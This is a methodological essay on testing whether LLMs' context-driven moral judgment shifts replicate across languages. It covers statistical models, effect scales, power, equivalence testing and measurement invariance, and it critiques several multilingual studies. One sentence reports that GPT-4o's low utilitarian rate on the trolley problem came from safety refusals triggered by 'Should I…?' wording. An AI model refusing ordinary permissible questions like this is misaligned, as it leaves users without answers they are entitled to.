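In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026), six models rated the acceptability of actions such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages. Some stories stated outright that an institution had failed, some left this ambiguous, and control stories had nothing to do with institutions. Ratings varied more across languages in the ambiguous stories than in the controls (p = 0.007), but not significantly more in the explicit stories than in the controls (p = 0.142). The preregistered primary test compared the ambiguous and explicit stories directly, and it was not significant even though it was one-tailed (p = 0.086). Powdthavee calls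 the first two results a clear dissociation, but lists the primary test's result among the limitations.

A separate test in Hindi is enough to support the weaker claim that the shift is positive there too, but any claim about its size relative to the shift in English requires estimating the difference between the two shifts.

### A model for all the answers

If every scenario has the same number of answers in each condition, researchers can simply average the scenarios' differences in shifts. A mixed-effects model is more flexible. It copes with missing answers and human participants, and it estimates both the average effects and how much they vary between scenarios. For scenario s, it is

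log-odds of breaking the rule = β₀ + β₁V + β₂H + β₃VH + aₛ + bₛV + cₛH + dₛVH

V is 1 for the variation and 0 for the base scenario. H is 1 for Hindi and 0 for English. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of breaking the rule.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Average tendency to break the rule in the English base scenarios |
| β₁ | Average shift in English |
| β₂ | Average gap between Hindi and English in the base scenarios |
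| β₃ | Average difference in shifts |
| aₛ, bₛ, cₛ, dₛ | How far scenario s departs from each of those four averages |

The average shift in Hindi is β₁ + β₃, so to test whether the shift differs between the languages, we test whether β₃ differs from zero. Each additional language adds its own β₂ and β₃.

Leaving out dₛ would make the result look too certain, because asking about the hostages 60 times gives a lot of information about that scenario but none about the others. With 108 scenarios and 60 answers to each, there are 6,480 answers per version and language. Treating them as independent gives the average difference in shifts a standard error of about 0.012 on the probability scale. If the difference varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correct figure is 0.25/√108, or 0.024.

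Sauter and Schirmer fitted a simpler model to their human survey, with one random term for each participant and one for each scenario. It assumes that a contextual variation has the same effect, in log-odds, on every person and in every dilemma. The participant term captures how readily someone breaks rules in general, though Sauter and Schirmer describe it as capturing moral "elasticity". Measuring elasticity would require another term for how much each person's answers change with context. A multilingual survey should include that term along with the four scenario terms.

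### When the scale decides the verdict

The CPS is a change in probability, while β₃ is in log-odds. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| Language | Base | Variation | Change in probability | Change in odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 | 0.053 to 0.136 | 2.6 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.667 to 1.000 | 1.5 |

The shift is larger in Hindi when measured in probability (the difference in shifts is +0.03) but larger in English when measured in odds (β₃ is −0.55). Both calculations are correct, and they rank the languages differently because the base rates are so far apart.

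Probability is the better scale for questions about what users will experience. If 1,000 people ask in each language, the added detail changes about 70 answers in English and 100 in Hindi. Probability is also easier to explain, and the published English results use it.

Odds are better for testing whether the detail carries the same weight in the model's decision in each language. If considerations add up in log-odds, a consideration of equal weight produces a smaller CPS when the starting probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. That assumption may not hold for a language model. Odds can also make trivial changes look large. For example, going from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds but changes only two answers in a hundred.

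A study should report the shifts on both scales. If both give the same direction, the choice of scale doesn't matter much. If they give different directions, the study should conclude that the languages differ in their base rates and that how their shifts compare depends on the scale.

Researchers who fit the mixed model can calculate the CPS from its predictions, but they should average those predictions over the actual scenarios. In the human survey, the relational coefficient of 0.678 raises the predicted probability from 0.61 to 0.75. This rise of 0.14 is larger than the measured CPS of 0.122 because the prediction is for a typical person and dilemma, where probabilities move easily, while the measured CPS also includes dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed.

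### How many scenarios to use

The number of scenarios needed to detect a difference D with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = (2.8 × SD / D)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the difference in shifts between scenarios. With an SD of 0.25, the formula gives these results.

| Scenarios | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 (the English human survey) | 0.16 |
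| 108 (scenarios with all three variations) | 0.07 |
| 178 (all relational variations) | 0.05 |
| 269 (all consequentialist variations) | 0.04 |
| About 540 | 0.03 |

The value of 0.25 is an assumption, which a pilot study should replace. It seems slightly cautious. Judging by Sauter and Schirmer's reported effect sizes, the standard deviation of people's shifts across dilemmas was 0.11 to 0.16. If shifts in two languages varied that much independently, the standard deviation of their difference would be 0.15 to 0.23. Models may vary more than this, since some completely reversed their answers in single dilemmas.

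Most English shifts lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so studies with these sample sizes could miss even the complete loss of a shift in another language. If the average relational shift of 0.05 disappeared in Hindi, a study with 108 scenarios would have only about a 55% chance of detecting the change. With 20 scenarios, a study would miss the disappearance of a 0.15 shift about a quarter of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take more than the 302 scenarios in Contextual MoralChoice.

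Extra repeats help only a little, so money is better spent on writing and translating more scenarios. If the 0.25 includes the random variation in 60 answers per version, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable difference with 108 scenarios from 0.07 to about 0.06. Cutting the repeats from ten to four would raise it to about 0.08.

### Showing that a pattern did replicate

To show that a pattern replicated across languages, researchers need an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference between two shifts may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. They fix a margin, such as ±0.05, before seeing the data, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in shifts falls within it. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

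Here are four invented results with a margin of ±0.05. The first three come from 108 scenarios and the last from about 1,000.

| Difference in shifts | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.03 to 0.04 | Equivalent |
| 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Different |
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Equivalent, although significantly different from zero |

The inconclusive result is the one researchers most often misreport as a replication. In the last row, the languages differ, but by less than the smallest difference the designer had decided would matter.

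The equivalence margin has to be smaller than the English shift. With a margin of 0.07, relational shifts of 0.05 in English and zero in Hindi would count as equivalent. One reasonable rule is to use half the English shift, which gives margins of 0.05 for the average consequentialist shift, 0.03 for the emotional and 0.025 for the relational. If the true difference is zero and the SD is again 0.25, 80% power requires about 215, 595 and 860 scenarios. Contextual MoralChoice has 269, 138 and 178, so it could show that the consequentialist shift replicates in another language, but it is far too small to show this for the other two.

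### Many languages and models

Comparing each of 22 models in five other languages with the same model in English, for three variations, takes 330 tests. If no real differences existed, about 16 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and a report that highlighted the most striking model and language would be describing a chance result.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. They flag the largest p-value that falls below its threshold, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose five languages give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.038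 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first four languages. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for every language and flags only the first.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a search for languages that need a closer look. For a main claim, it is better to name one test in advance, such as the difference in relational shifts averaged over all models. A claim that a pattern replicates in *every* language needs no correction for multiple testing, because every equivalence test has to succeed. But it does need larger samples, since five independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only about a third of the time.

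No statistical correction accounts for choices made after seeing the data. In Powdthavee's study, the correlation between moral divergence and the distance between countries' institutions was 0.16 (p = 0.206) across nine languages. Without Chinese, it rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033). The paper gives reasons for treating Chinese as an exception and rightly labels the analysis exploratory. But any of the nine languages could have been left out, and it might have been possible to find reasons for excluding several of them.

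### Correlations with noisy human data

Researchers can estimate how far noise in a human survey lowers its correlation with a model's shifts. If the model's own shifts are precise, the expected correlation is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the human shifts that isn't sampling noise. In the English survey, that noise is around 0.12 per dilemma, and the relational shifts have a standard deviation of 0.16. Their reliability is therefore about 1 − 0.12²/0.16² = 0.44, and a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.40. The consequentialist shifts have a standard deviation of 0.11, which is no larger than the noise, so the survey may contain almost no information about which consequentialist details moved people most.

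Unequal sample sizes can create a false difference between populations. Suppose a model's true correlation with people is 0.60 in both English and Hindi, and people's true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 200 English speakers per version, the expected correlation is about 0.54. With 30 Hindi speakers per version, it is about 0.37, so the model would seem to match Hindi speakers less well. Researchers can avoid this by using samples of equal size, or by estimating each survey's reliability from how well two random halves of the participants agree.

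### Does the answer measure the same thing?

A precise difference in shifts is still misleading if the answers measure different things in each language. Measurement equivalence, which psychologists also call measurement invariance, means that the answers measure the same thing in each language. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, defines it formally as the condition that once we know a person's true position on a trait, their group should not help us predict their answers.

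The standard tests apply to questionnaires with several items per trait. Researchers model each answer as

answer = τ + λ × trait + noise

The intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and the loading λ is how much the answer changes with the trait. There are different levels of equivalence.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
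| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | Relationships and changes within each group |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | Average scores |

The metric level matters most for shifts. If the Hindi wording makes smuggling sound slightly worse in both versions of a scenario, τ changes by the same amount in each, and subtracting one from the other removes the change. But a weaker loading doesn't cancel. If Hindi answers respond half as strongly to the underlying judgment, the shift is also half as large. For two-option answers, the wording effect cancels in log-odds but not in probability, which is another reason to report both.

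Researchers usually fit the three models in turn and check how much the fit worsens. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) accepts a stricter level if three measures of fit each change by no more than 0.01. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology seems. The CFI, a common measure of fit, fell from 0.974 to 0.971 at the metric level and 0.964 at the scalar level, so the paper concluded that average scores were comparable. But another measure, the SRMR, rose from 0.031 to 0.055 at the metric level, so the scale would have failed at that level under the nudges paper's rule.

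Values surveys often fail tests of equivalence across countries. According to *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), tests have repeatedly rejected full scalar equivalence for measures built from the World Values Survey, and one study judged its value orientations comparable only among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. Researchers dispute how much this matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that Welzel, who created one of these measures, rejects strict equivalence as a requirement. Rankings of countries may still hold when a lack of equivalence makes exact distances unreliable. The problem is therefore more serious for a study that scores a model by its numerical distance from national averages than for one that compares shifts.

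### Finding the scenarios that behave differently

Sometimes most items are comparable and a few are not. An item shows differential item functioning if it behaves differently in one group even after accounting for the overall difference between the groups. Here are invented relational shifts for one model.

| Scenario | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
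| Hostages | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Tax fraud | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Stolen clothes | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Hospital waiting list | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.30 |

The average difference is −0.076, which suggests that the model responds much less to relationships in Hindi, but it is −0.02 without the hospital scenario. The translator may have used a word for "brother" that also covers cousins, or jumping the queue for a relative may mean something different in India. Only someone who knows both languages can tell why this scenario differs, so the study should report the average with and without the hospital scenario.

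Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran such a test on language models using translated knowledge tests. About 100 models answered school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty in each language from which models got it right. They used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranking as anchors to put English and the other language on one scale. They then tested the remaining questions for differences in difficulty, using a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

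Unlike moral dilemmas, these test questions have right answers, so the percentages don't carry over. The models were also small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Still, if translation changes how a third or more of factual questions behave, it may well affect moral dilemmas too. Dhar and colleagues also found that difficulty rankings were less consistent across languages for business, humanities and social science questions than for science and medicine.

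*Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) reports a survey of people in which two questions functioned differently between the two language forms. Giving those questions separate parameters for each form left the other estimates essentially unchanged. The paper advises users of the survey either to do the same or to compare the forms only on the remaining questions.

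### Response styles

In studies that use ratings instead of choices, a difference between languages in how people or models use the scale can also be mistaken for a moral difference. Some tend to agree with whatever they read (acquiescence), and some tend to choose the ends of the scale.

A constant tendency to agree (acquiescence) raises both ratings equally, so it mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, unless the ratings reach the top of the scale. A preference for the ends of the scale can exaggerate the shift. If opinion moves from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, respondents who double their distance from the midpoint will report a move from 2 to 4, which is twice the actual shift.

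In language models, such habits can overwhelm the content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items point towards a trait ("I worry about things") and others away from it ("I keep my cool"). A nervous person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Agreement with both indicates a response bias. With F as the average rating on the forward items, R as the average on the reversed ones and M as the midpoint, the two components are

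trait = M + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − M

A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave every item the same number. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but didn't disappear.

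A moral study can borrow this design by asking how acceptable an action is in some sessions and how wrong it is in others. The reversed ratings need careful handling. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) re-examined a published finding that GPT-5.4 mini was far more inclined to agree than people were, with a gap of 1.29. Reversed items were already flipped in the human data file but not in the model's, and the index measured something other than agreement. After corrections, the gap was 0.21 standard deviations.

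Two-option questions have a similar problem. A model that always picks the first option has a CPS of zero, and if it does so regardless of content only some of the time, its CPS shrinks in proportion. For example, a model that answers "yes" regardless of content half of the time in Hindi will have half the CPS in that question form. Misreading the scenario can shrink a shift in the same way.

### What a small study can check

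The standard tests require a questionnaire whose items measure a common trait, and there is little reason to think that a single trait underlies Contextual MoralChoice's dilemmas, which cover ten rules. The tests also need many different respondents, and a thousand answers from one model still come from a single respondent. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) worked around this second problem by having a model simulate a varied population. It found metric equivalence between simulated men and women, but only limited evidence of scalar equivalence. These results reflect how the model portrays men and women more than how it answers as itself.

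Existing work on language models has tested equivalence mainly between models and people, or on questions with right answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a personality test of three models in which the items did not group as expected, even where the usual measure of reliability looked acceptable. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores across languages and found a 20.2% gap between Arabic and English on one subscale. A gap like this could come from a faulty measure or from a real change in the model's answers, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. None of these studies tested moral dilemmas across languages.

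With 20 scenarios, a designer can look at each one. Sixty answers per version in each language give a single scenario's difference in shifts a standard error of up to 0.13, so only gaps of about 0.25 or more can be distinguished from noise. It is also worth recalculating the average with each scenario left out in turn, because if a model's answer reverses completely in one language and not in the other, that scenario alone moves the average by 0.05, as much as the whole relational shift in English. The closeness and severity ratings collected before the main study can help explain why a scenario stands out.

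## Separating cultural difference from weak language skill

A model's shift can be smaller in Hindi than in English because its Hindi is weak. If it misses the word for "brother", the relationship can't affect its answer. The results would look the same if the model had learned from Hindi text to give family less weight.

### What misreading does to a shift

Suppose a model misreads a share m of the items and answers those at random, choosing each action half of the time. If P is the probability of rule-breaking when it reads correctly, the measured probability is

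P′ = (1 − m)P + 0.5m

The last term is the same in the base scenario and the variation, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

CPS′ = (1 − m) × CPS

With m = 0.3, a base of 0.20 becomes 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.29 and a variation of 0.35 becomes 0.395, so the shift falls from 0.15 to 0.105. The model seems more likely to break rules in Hindi and less responsive to context, although its values are the same in both languages.

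Random misreading shrinks every kind of shift by the same proportion. A 30% reduction, for example, would lower the English averages for consequentialist, emotional and relational variations from 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05 to 0.07, 0.042 and 0.035. If the consequentialist shift shrank in Hindi while the relational one grew, random misreading could not explain the pattern.

Real misreading is often less tidy. The table shows some other ways in which it could affect the same dilemma.

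| What goes wrong in Hindi | Base | Variation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 30% misread, answered at random | 0.29 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| 30% misread, answered by keeping the rule | 0.14 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| Changed detail missed in 30% of variations | 0.20 | 0.305 | 0.105 |
| 20% of base scenarios and 40% of variations misread, answered at random | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

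A model that handles a language poorly may default to cautious answers, which moves the base rate away from 0.5. Refusals can have this effect even in English. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers to the trolley problem came from safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I…?"

If the model misses only the changed detail, the base rate stays at 0.20, so comparing the base scenarios across languages doesn't reveal the problem. In the last row, the variation is harder to read than the base scenario, perhaps because it adds a clause with rarer words. The extra random answers push the variation's rate towards 0.5 and exactly make up for the lost shift, so the model looks equally sensitive in both languages.

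Some errors are systematic. A model that always takes *bhāī* to mean a cousin will consistently answer a different dilemma from the one posed, and one that misses a "not" may shift its judgment in the wrong direction.

### English leads even against local judgments

Farid and colleagues tested whether models pick up a local morality along with a language. The current version of their paper, which differs greatly from the first, covers 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged items from four datasets:

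- MoralExceptQA, 148 English scenarios about justified exceptions to rules
- ETHICS, a large English collection with separate parts on common sense, duty, justice, utilitarianism and virtue
- a sample of CMoralEval, with 6,072 items per language
- 194 dilemmas from UniMoral, with majority judgments from people answering in each language

The first three were machine-translated. The score is weighted F1, which measures agreement with the human labels. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between two options scores about 0.5.

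The models did not match Chinese labels best in Chinese or Hindi speakers' labels best in Hindi, although we would expect both if each language brought out its speakers' morality. English scored highest on MoralExceptQA and on every part of ETHICS, which is unsurprising because those labels came from English. On CMoralEval, Farid and colleagues name Russian as the best language at 0.51, although their published scores for individual models average slightly higher in English (0.52). Both figures are so close to guessing that this dataset is weak evidence about which language helps.

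The UniMoral results are more striking. The table gives the average of all 13 models and the scores of three of them.

| Language | All 13 models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
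| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The Hindi average is too low to explain by random misreading, which could lower a score only to about 0.5. Cultural difference is also unlikely to explain it, since the models would have to choose the opposite of what local people chose in most dilemmas. Only two models, both from the Llama family, scored above 0.5 in Hindi, and they did about as well in Hindi as in English. The other 11 scored between 0.13 and 0.35.

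Some of these failures probably come from the answer format. Each dataset had its own prompt in each language, and the model had to reply in a strict machine-readable format. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in Hindi on the justice part of ETHICS, which asks whether a reason for treating someone differently is acceptable. It scored 0.13 on the duty part, which asks whether an excuse for not doing something is acceptable. Neither a model's command of Hindi nor its moral views are likely to vary that much between two such similar tasks. Farid and colleagues show one case in which the Hindi reply contained no usable answer, but they don't state how they scored such replies. A model that gives the same answer every time can also score far below 0.5 if that answer is seldom correct.

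A model can therefore score low because it misread the dilemma, gave an unusable answer, or understood the dilemma but disagreed with the local participants. The labels can also lower the score, because a majority of three people is an unreliable guide to what a population thinks. On UniMoral, the models' verdicts in English and Russian differed in at most 13% of cases, but the Russian score was 0.18 lower. That gap is probably too large to come from changed verdicts alone, so different labels or missing answers likely contributed.

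Researchers could use the existing data to help separate the two explanations by scoring the models' *English* answers against the Hindi speakers' labels. If the models' answers matched these labels well in English but poorly in Hindi, the problem would be reading or answering in Hindi. If they matched poorly in both languages, it would be more likely that the models' moral judgments differ from the participants'.

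### Is translation ruled out?

Farid and colleagues conclude that translation can't be the main explanation for the English advantage, partly on the grounds that the scenarios and judgments in UniMoral are both native to each language. But Kumar and Jurgens, who built the dataset, report machine-translating the scenarios from English, and Lee and colleagues also class the dataset as a direct translation. If the scenarios were translated, UniMoral doesn't rule out translation as a cause.

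Their other evidence comes from sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They embedded three groups of scenarios from the translated datasets: those the models had judged correctly in every language, in no language, and only in the source language. They plotted ten random scenarios from each group in two dimensions. Translations of the same scenario lay close together, apart from other scenarios.

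This shows that a story about a personal trainer was still recognizably about one in Arabic, but not that the translation preserved the detail the judgment depends on. Changing "brother" to "cousin" would hardly move a point on such a plot. A more convincing check would include deliberately damaged translations, with a negation removed or a relationship changed, and test whether the method detects them. Native speakers also compared five translation systems on a sample and usually found the chosen one closest in meaning to the original. This was a sensible way to choose a system, but it doesn't measure how many errors the system made.

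### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

Farid and colleagues also report that the models' reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate Qwen3.5-27B's explanations against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism ranked first in every language except Hindi, where the top framework was deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. An expert who checked 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations mostly agreed with the ratings.

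The prompts account for part of this similarity, so it suggests less strongly than it first appears that the models apply one shared morality and make mistakes in some languages. In the utilitarian part of ETHICS, for example, the prompt included an instruction to judge by overall well-being, whatever the language. The frameworks also came from a single model's explanations, which may not describe how it reached its verdicts.

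For UniMoral, the researchers tested whether the moral values of the people who had judged a dilemma predicted the models' choices, and they found few links. Concern for care predicted the choices in none of the six languages, and no value did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models fail to reflect local values, because the prompts as described gave the model a dilemma but no profile of the people who had judged it. If those people received dilemmas more or less at random, their values would have no reason to predict the model's answer, even if the model perfectly shared the average outlook of their society.

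Finally, the researchers traced the answers of one model, OLMo-2-32B, to its public training text. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched retrieved passages verbatim, and the proportion was similarly low in other languages. A large web crawl supplied more than 90% of the retrieved documents for English answers but only 18% for Russian ones. The method capped how much matching text it kept, so the 3% may understate the copying. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text equally, so copying doesn't explain the scores. But the tracing doesn't show whether the model understood a dilemma. OLMo-2 is also a mainly English model, and it scored 0.13 on UniMoral in Hindi.

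Farid and colleagues group the differences they found into five types of "moral reasoning failure", including "asymmetric judgments", in which a model gives different verdicts on parallel scenarios. Some of these may not be moral failures. To find out, a study needs controls that measure language skill separately from moral judgment.

Such controls can only rule out weak language skill. To call the remaining difference cultural, researchers also need a survey showing that Hindi speakers differ from English speakers in the same direction as the model's Hindi answers differ from its English ones.

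### Asking about the changed detail

The most direct control is a comprehension question. After the relational version of the medicine dilemma, researchers could ask the model in Hindi, "Who needs the medicine?" and offer four options: your brother, your neighbor, a colleague or a stranger. They could also ask which of the two actions is illegal, since a model might recognize the brother but misread the choice. Both questions belong in a separate session, because asking them alongside the dilemma would draw attention to the relationship.

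The results can supply the m in the formula. If the model understands a share r of the items and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is

r + (1 − r)/4

A score of 77.5% means the model catches the detail 70% of the time (r = 0.70) and misses it 30% of the time (m = 0.30). Weak language skill alone would then reduce an English shift of 0.15 to 0.105 in Hindi, so a measured shift close to 0.105 fits that explanation. If the model answers 99% of the questions correctly and still shifts by only 0.105, missing the detail can't explain the smaller shift, and a difference in moral weight becomes more plausible.

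It also helps to recalculate the shifts using only the dilemmas the model understood in both languages. If the gap between the languages closes, weak language skill probably caused it. The English shift has to come from the same dilemmas, because those that are easy to understand in Hindi may have larger or smaller shifts even in English.

MCLASH, the dataset by Lee and colleagues, tests whether a model can use a fact, which is harder than finding one. The correct answer follows from a described character's values and doesn't depend on local opinion. With their two-step prompts but no extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 71 out of 100 in English, 64 in Spanish and 47 in Hindi. These gaps suggest a difference in skill more than in culture, although the adapted situations differ between languages and the method made the model reason in the language of the question.

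A designer could borrow the idea by describing a character who puts family before the law and asking the model what that character would do in each version of the scenario. If the model's answers for the character shift fully in Hindi but its own answers don't, the model can evidently use the detail that differs between versions.

### Rewording within a language

Native speakers can write several natural wordings of each dilemma in Hindi and in English. Suppose three English wordings give shifts of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, while three Hindi wordings give 0.02, 0.09 and 0.19. The Hindi average is lower, at 0.10, but the shifts vary so much with the wording that unreliable reading is the likelier explanation. Hindi shifts of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 would instead show a stable difference from English, as we would expect if the model gave the relationship less weight in Hindi.

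A result can be stable across wordings because the model makes the same mistake in each one. If all three wordings use *bhāī*, a model that takes it to mean "cousin" will do so every time, so at least one should use *sagā bhāī* ("full brother"). Another should use short sentences and common words. If the shift grows when the Hindi becomes simpler, that points fairly clearly to weak language skill.

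The English rewordings are necessary because models can be unstable in English too. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Is it morally permissible…?" instead of "Should I…?", 99% of its answers to the trolley problem were utilitarian. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a press summary of research on dilemmas for self-driving cars, reports that labeling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice. Rewordings of a story should therefore keep the question and the labels the same, or the study will be testing several things at once.

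### Changes that shouldn't matter

A model that understands a dilemma should take into account that the victim is the user's brother and ignore the weather. The baseline for this control is how much irrelevant changes shift a model's answers in English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged them. The irrelevant edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added a remark about, say, the weather.

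| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

The first three rows come from the full set of posts and the last three from a sample of 100 unedited ones. For comparison, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of posts when they judged the same text three times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that irrelevant edits have little effect beyond this noise.

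That comparison slightly favors the models. The 8.3% counts every post on which any of three runs differed, while a flip means that one new run differed from the most common verdict. Rerunning the unedited posts would therefore flip fewer than 8.3% of them, probably about 3% to 5.5%, so irrelevant edits seem to have a small effect of their own. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, which flipped on 7.3% of edited posts but gave inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9% of unedited ones.

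These figures are flip rates, so they can't be compared with a CPS of 0.05 or 0.15. The flips after irrelevant edits went about equally in both directions, so they would mostly cancel out in an average shift. This is mildly reassuring about the English findings, because it suggests that adding arbitrary text would not by itself produce a consistent shift towards rule-breaking. However, this is an inference from different models and a different task.

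Retelling a story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, so a Hindi translation that turns "you" into "a man" could change a model's answers without changing the facts. Some of those flips may come from the prompt rather than the point of view, because the retold stories also had different instructions and answer labels. Moving the instructions was enough to flip more than a fifth of verdicts.

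In a multilingual study, each irrelevant change should be about as long as the relevant one and appear in every language. Here are invented shifts for English and for two models reading Hindi.

| Change | English | Hindi, model A | Hindi, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger becomes a brother | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant detail | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Difference | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Model A responds to almost any edit in Hindi, which suggests weak language skill. Model B distinguishes the detail about the brother from the irrelevant one, so a cultural explanation is still possible. But a model that misreads 30% of the text at random would also have an average shift near zero for irrelevant details, because its errors cancel out. A model can therefore pass this control despite reading poorly, so a study should report flip rates as well as average shifts.

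### Back-translated English

For this control, a translator puts the Hindi dilemmas back into English and the model answers them in English. Suppose the shift is 0.15 for the original English and 0.10 for the Hindi. If the back-translated English also gives 0.10, the translation probably changed the dilemmas, which would explain the gap without any difference in culture or skill. If it gives 0.15, the translation seems to have preserved the meaning. The gap then comes from how the model handles Hindi, which could still be weak skill or a different moral weighting.

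Back-translation, unlike an embedding plot, tests how translation affects the answers. It can miss errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English, so a drop in the back-translated version is more informative than no drop. The translator should know the purpose of the test and preserve any odd phrasing.

### A second model of known skill

A designer can also repeat the study with a model that separate tests show reads Hindi about as well as English. Suppose the first model shifts by 0.15 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. If the second shifts by 0.12 in both, the first model's gap was probably due to weak Hindi. If the second also shifts less in Hindi, weak Hindi is a less likely cause. The designer should compare each model's shift in Hindi with its own shift in English, because two models can differ in sensitivity for reasons unrelated to language.

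The test of language skill has to be independent of the moral dilemmas. It would be circular to call Llama-3.1-8B good at Hindi because it agreed with Hindi speakers and then use that agreement to show that the other models lacked skill. A better test would use passages with factual questions, written by Hindi speakers at about the same difficulty as the dilemmas.

Comparing several models from one family gives stronger evidence, because their training is more alike. If the gap between languages closes steadily as reading scores rise, language skill is the natural explanation for the gap. Model size is a poor substitute for reading scores. On UniMoral, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.69 in English and 0.35 in Arabic, while the largest scored 0.90 in both, but the two sizes in between did worse in Arabic than the smallest. In the Gemma 4 family, the Arabic score fell from 0.67 for the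 smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. The largest model is unlikely to know less Arabic than the smallest, so researchers should check its answers for format errors before drawing conclusions about its morality.

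## What existing multilingual studies show

As of early October 2026, no preprint appears to have repeated Contextual MoralChoice in a language other than English or measured the same kind of shift in several languages. Such a study may have been published elsewhere, but we don't know whether the shifts that Sauter and Schirmer found in English also occur in other languages, such as Hindi or Swahili.

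Powdthavee comes closest to testing whether models' moral sensitivity to context holds across languages. He gave models two versions of a scenario in nine languages, changing what it revealed about the circumstances. The next closest study used trolley problems in 107 languages to estimate how much weight models give to details such as a victim's age, and compared the results with human judgments. In MCLASH, Lee and colleagues vary a fictional character's values rather than the situation. Most other studies compare only overall judgments, which correspond to the base scenario.

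### Unreliable institutions in nine languages

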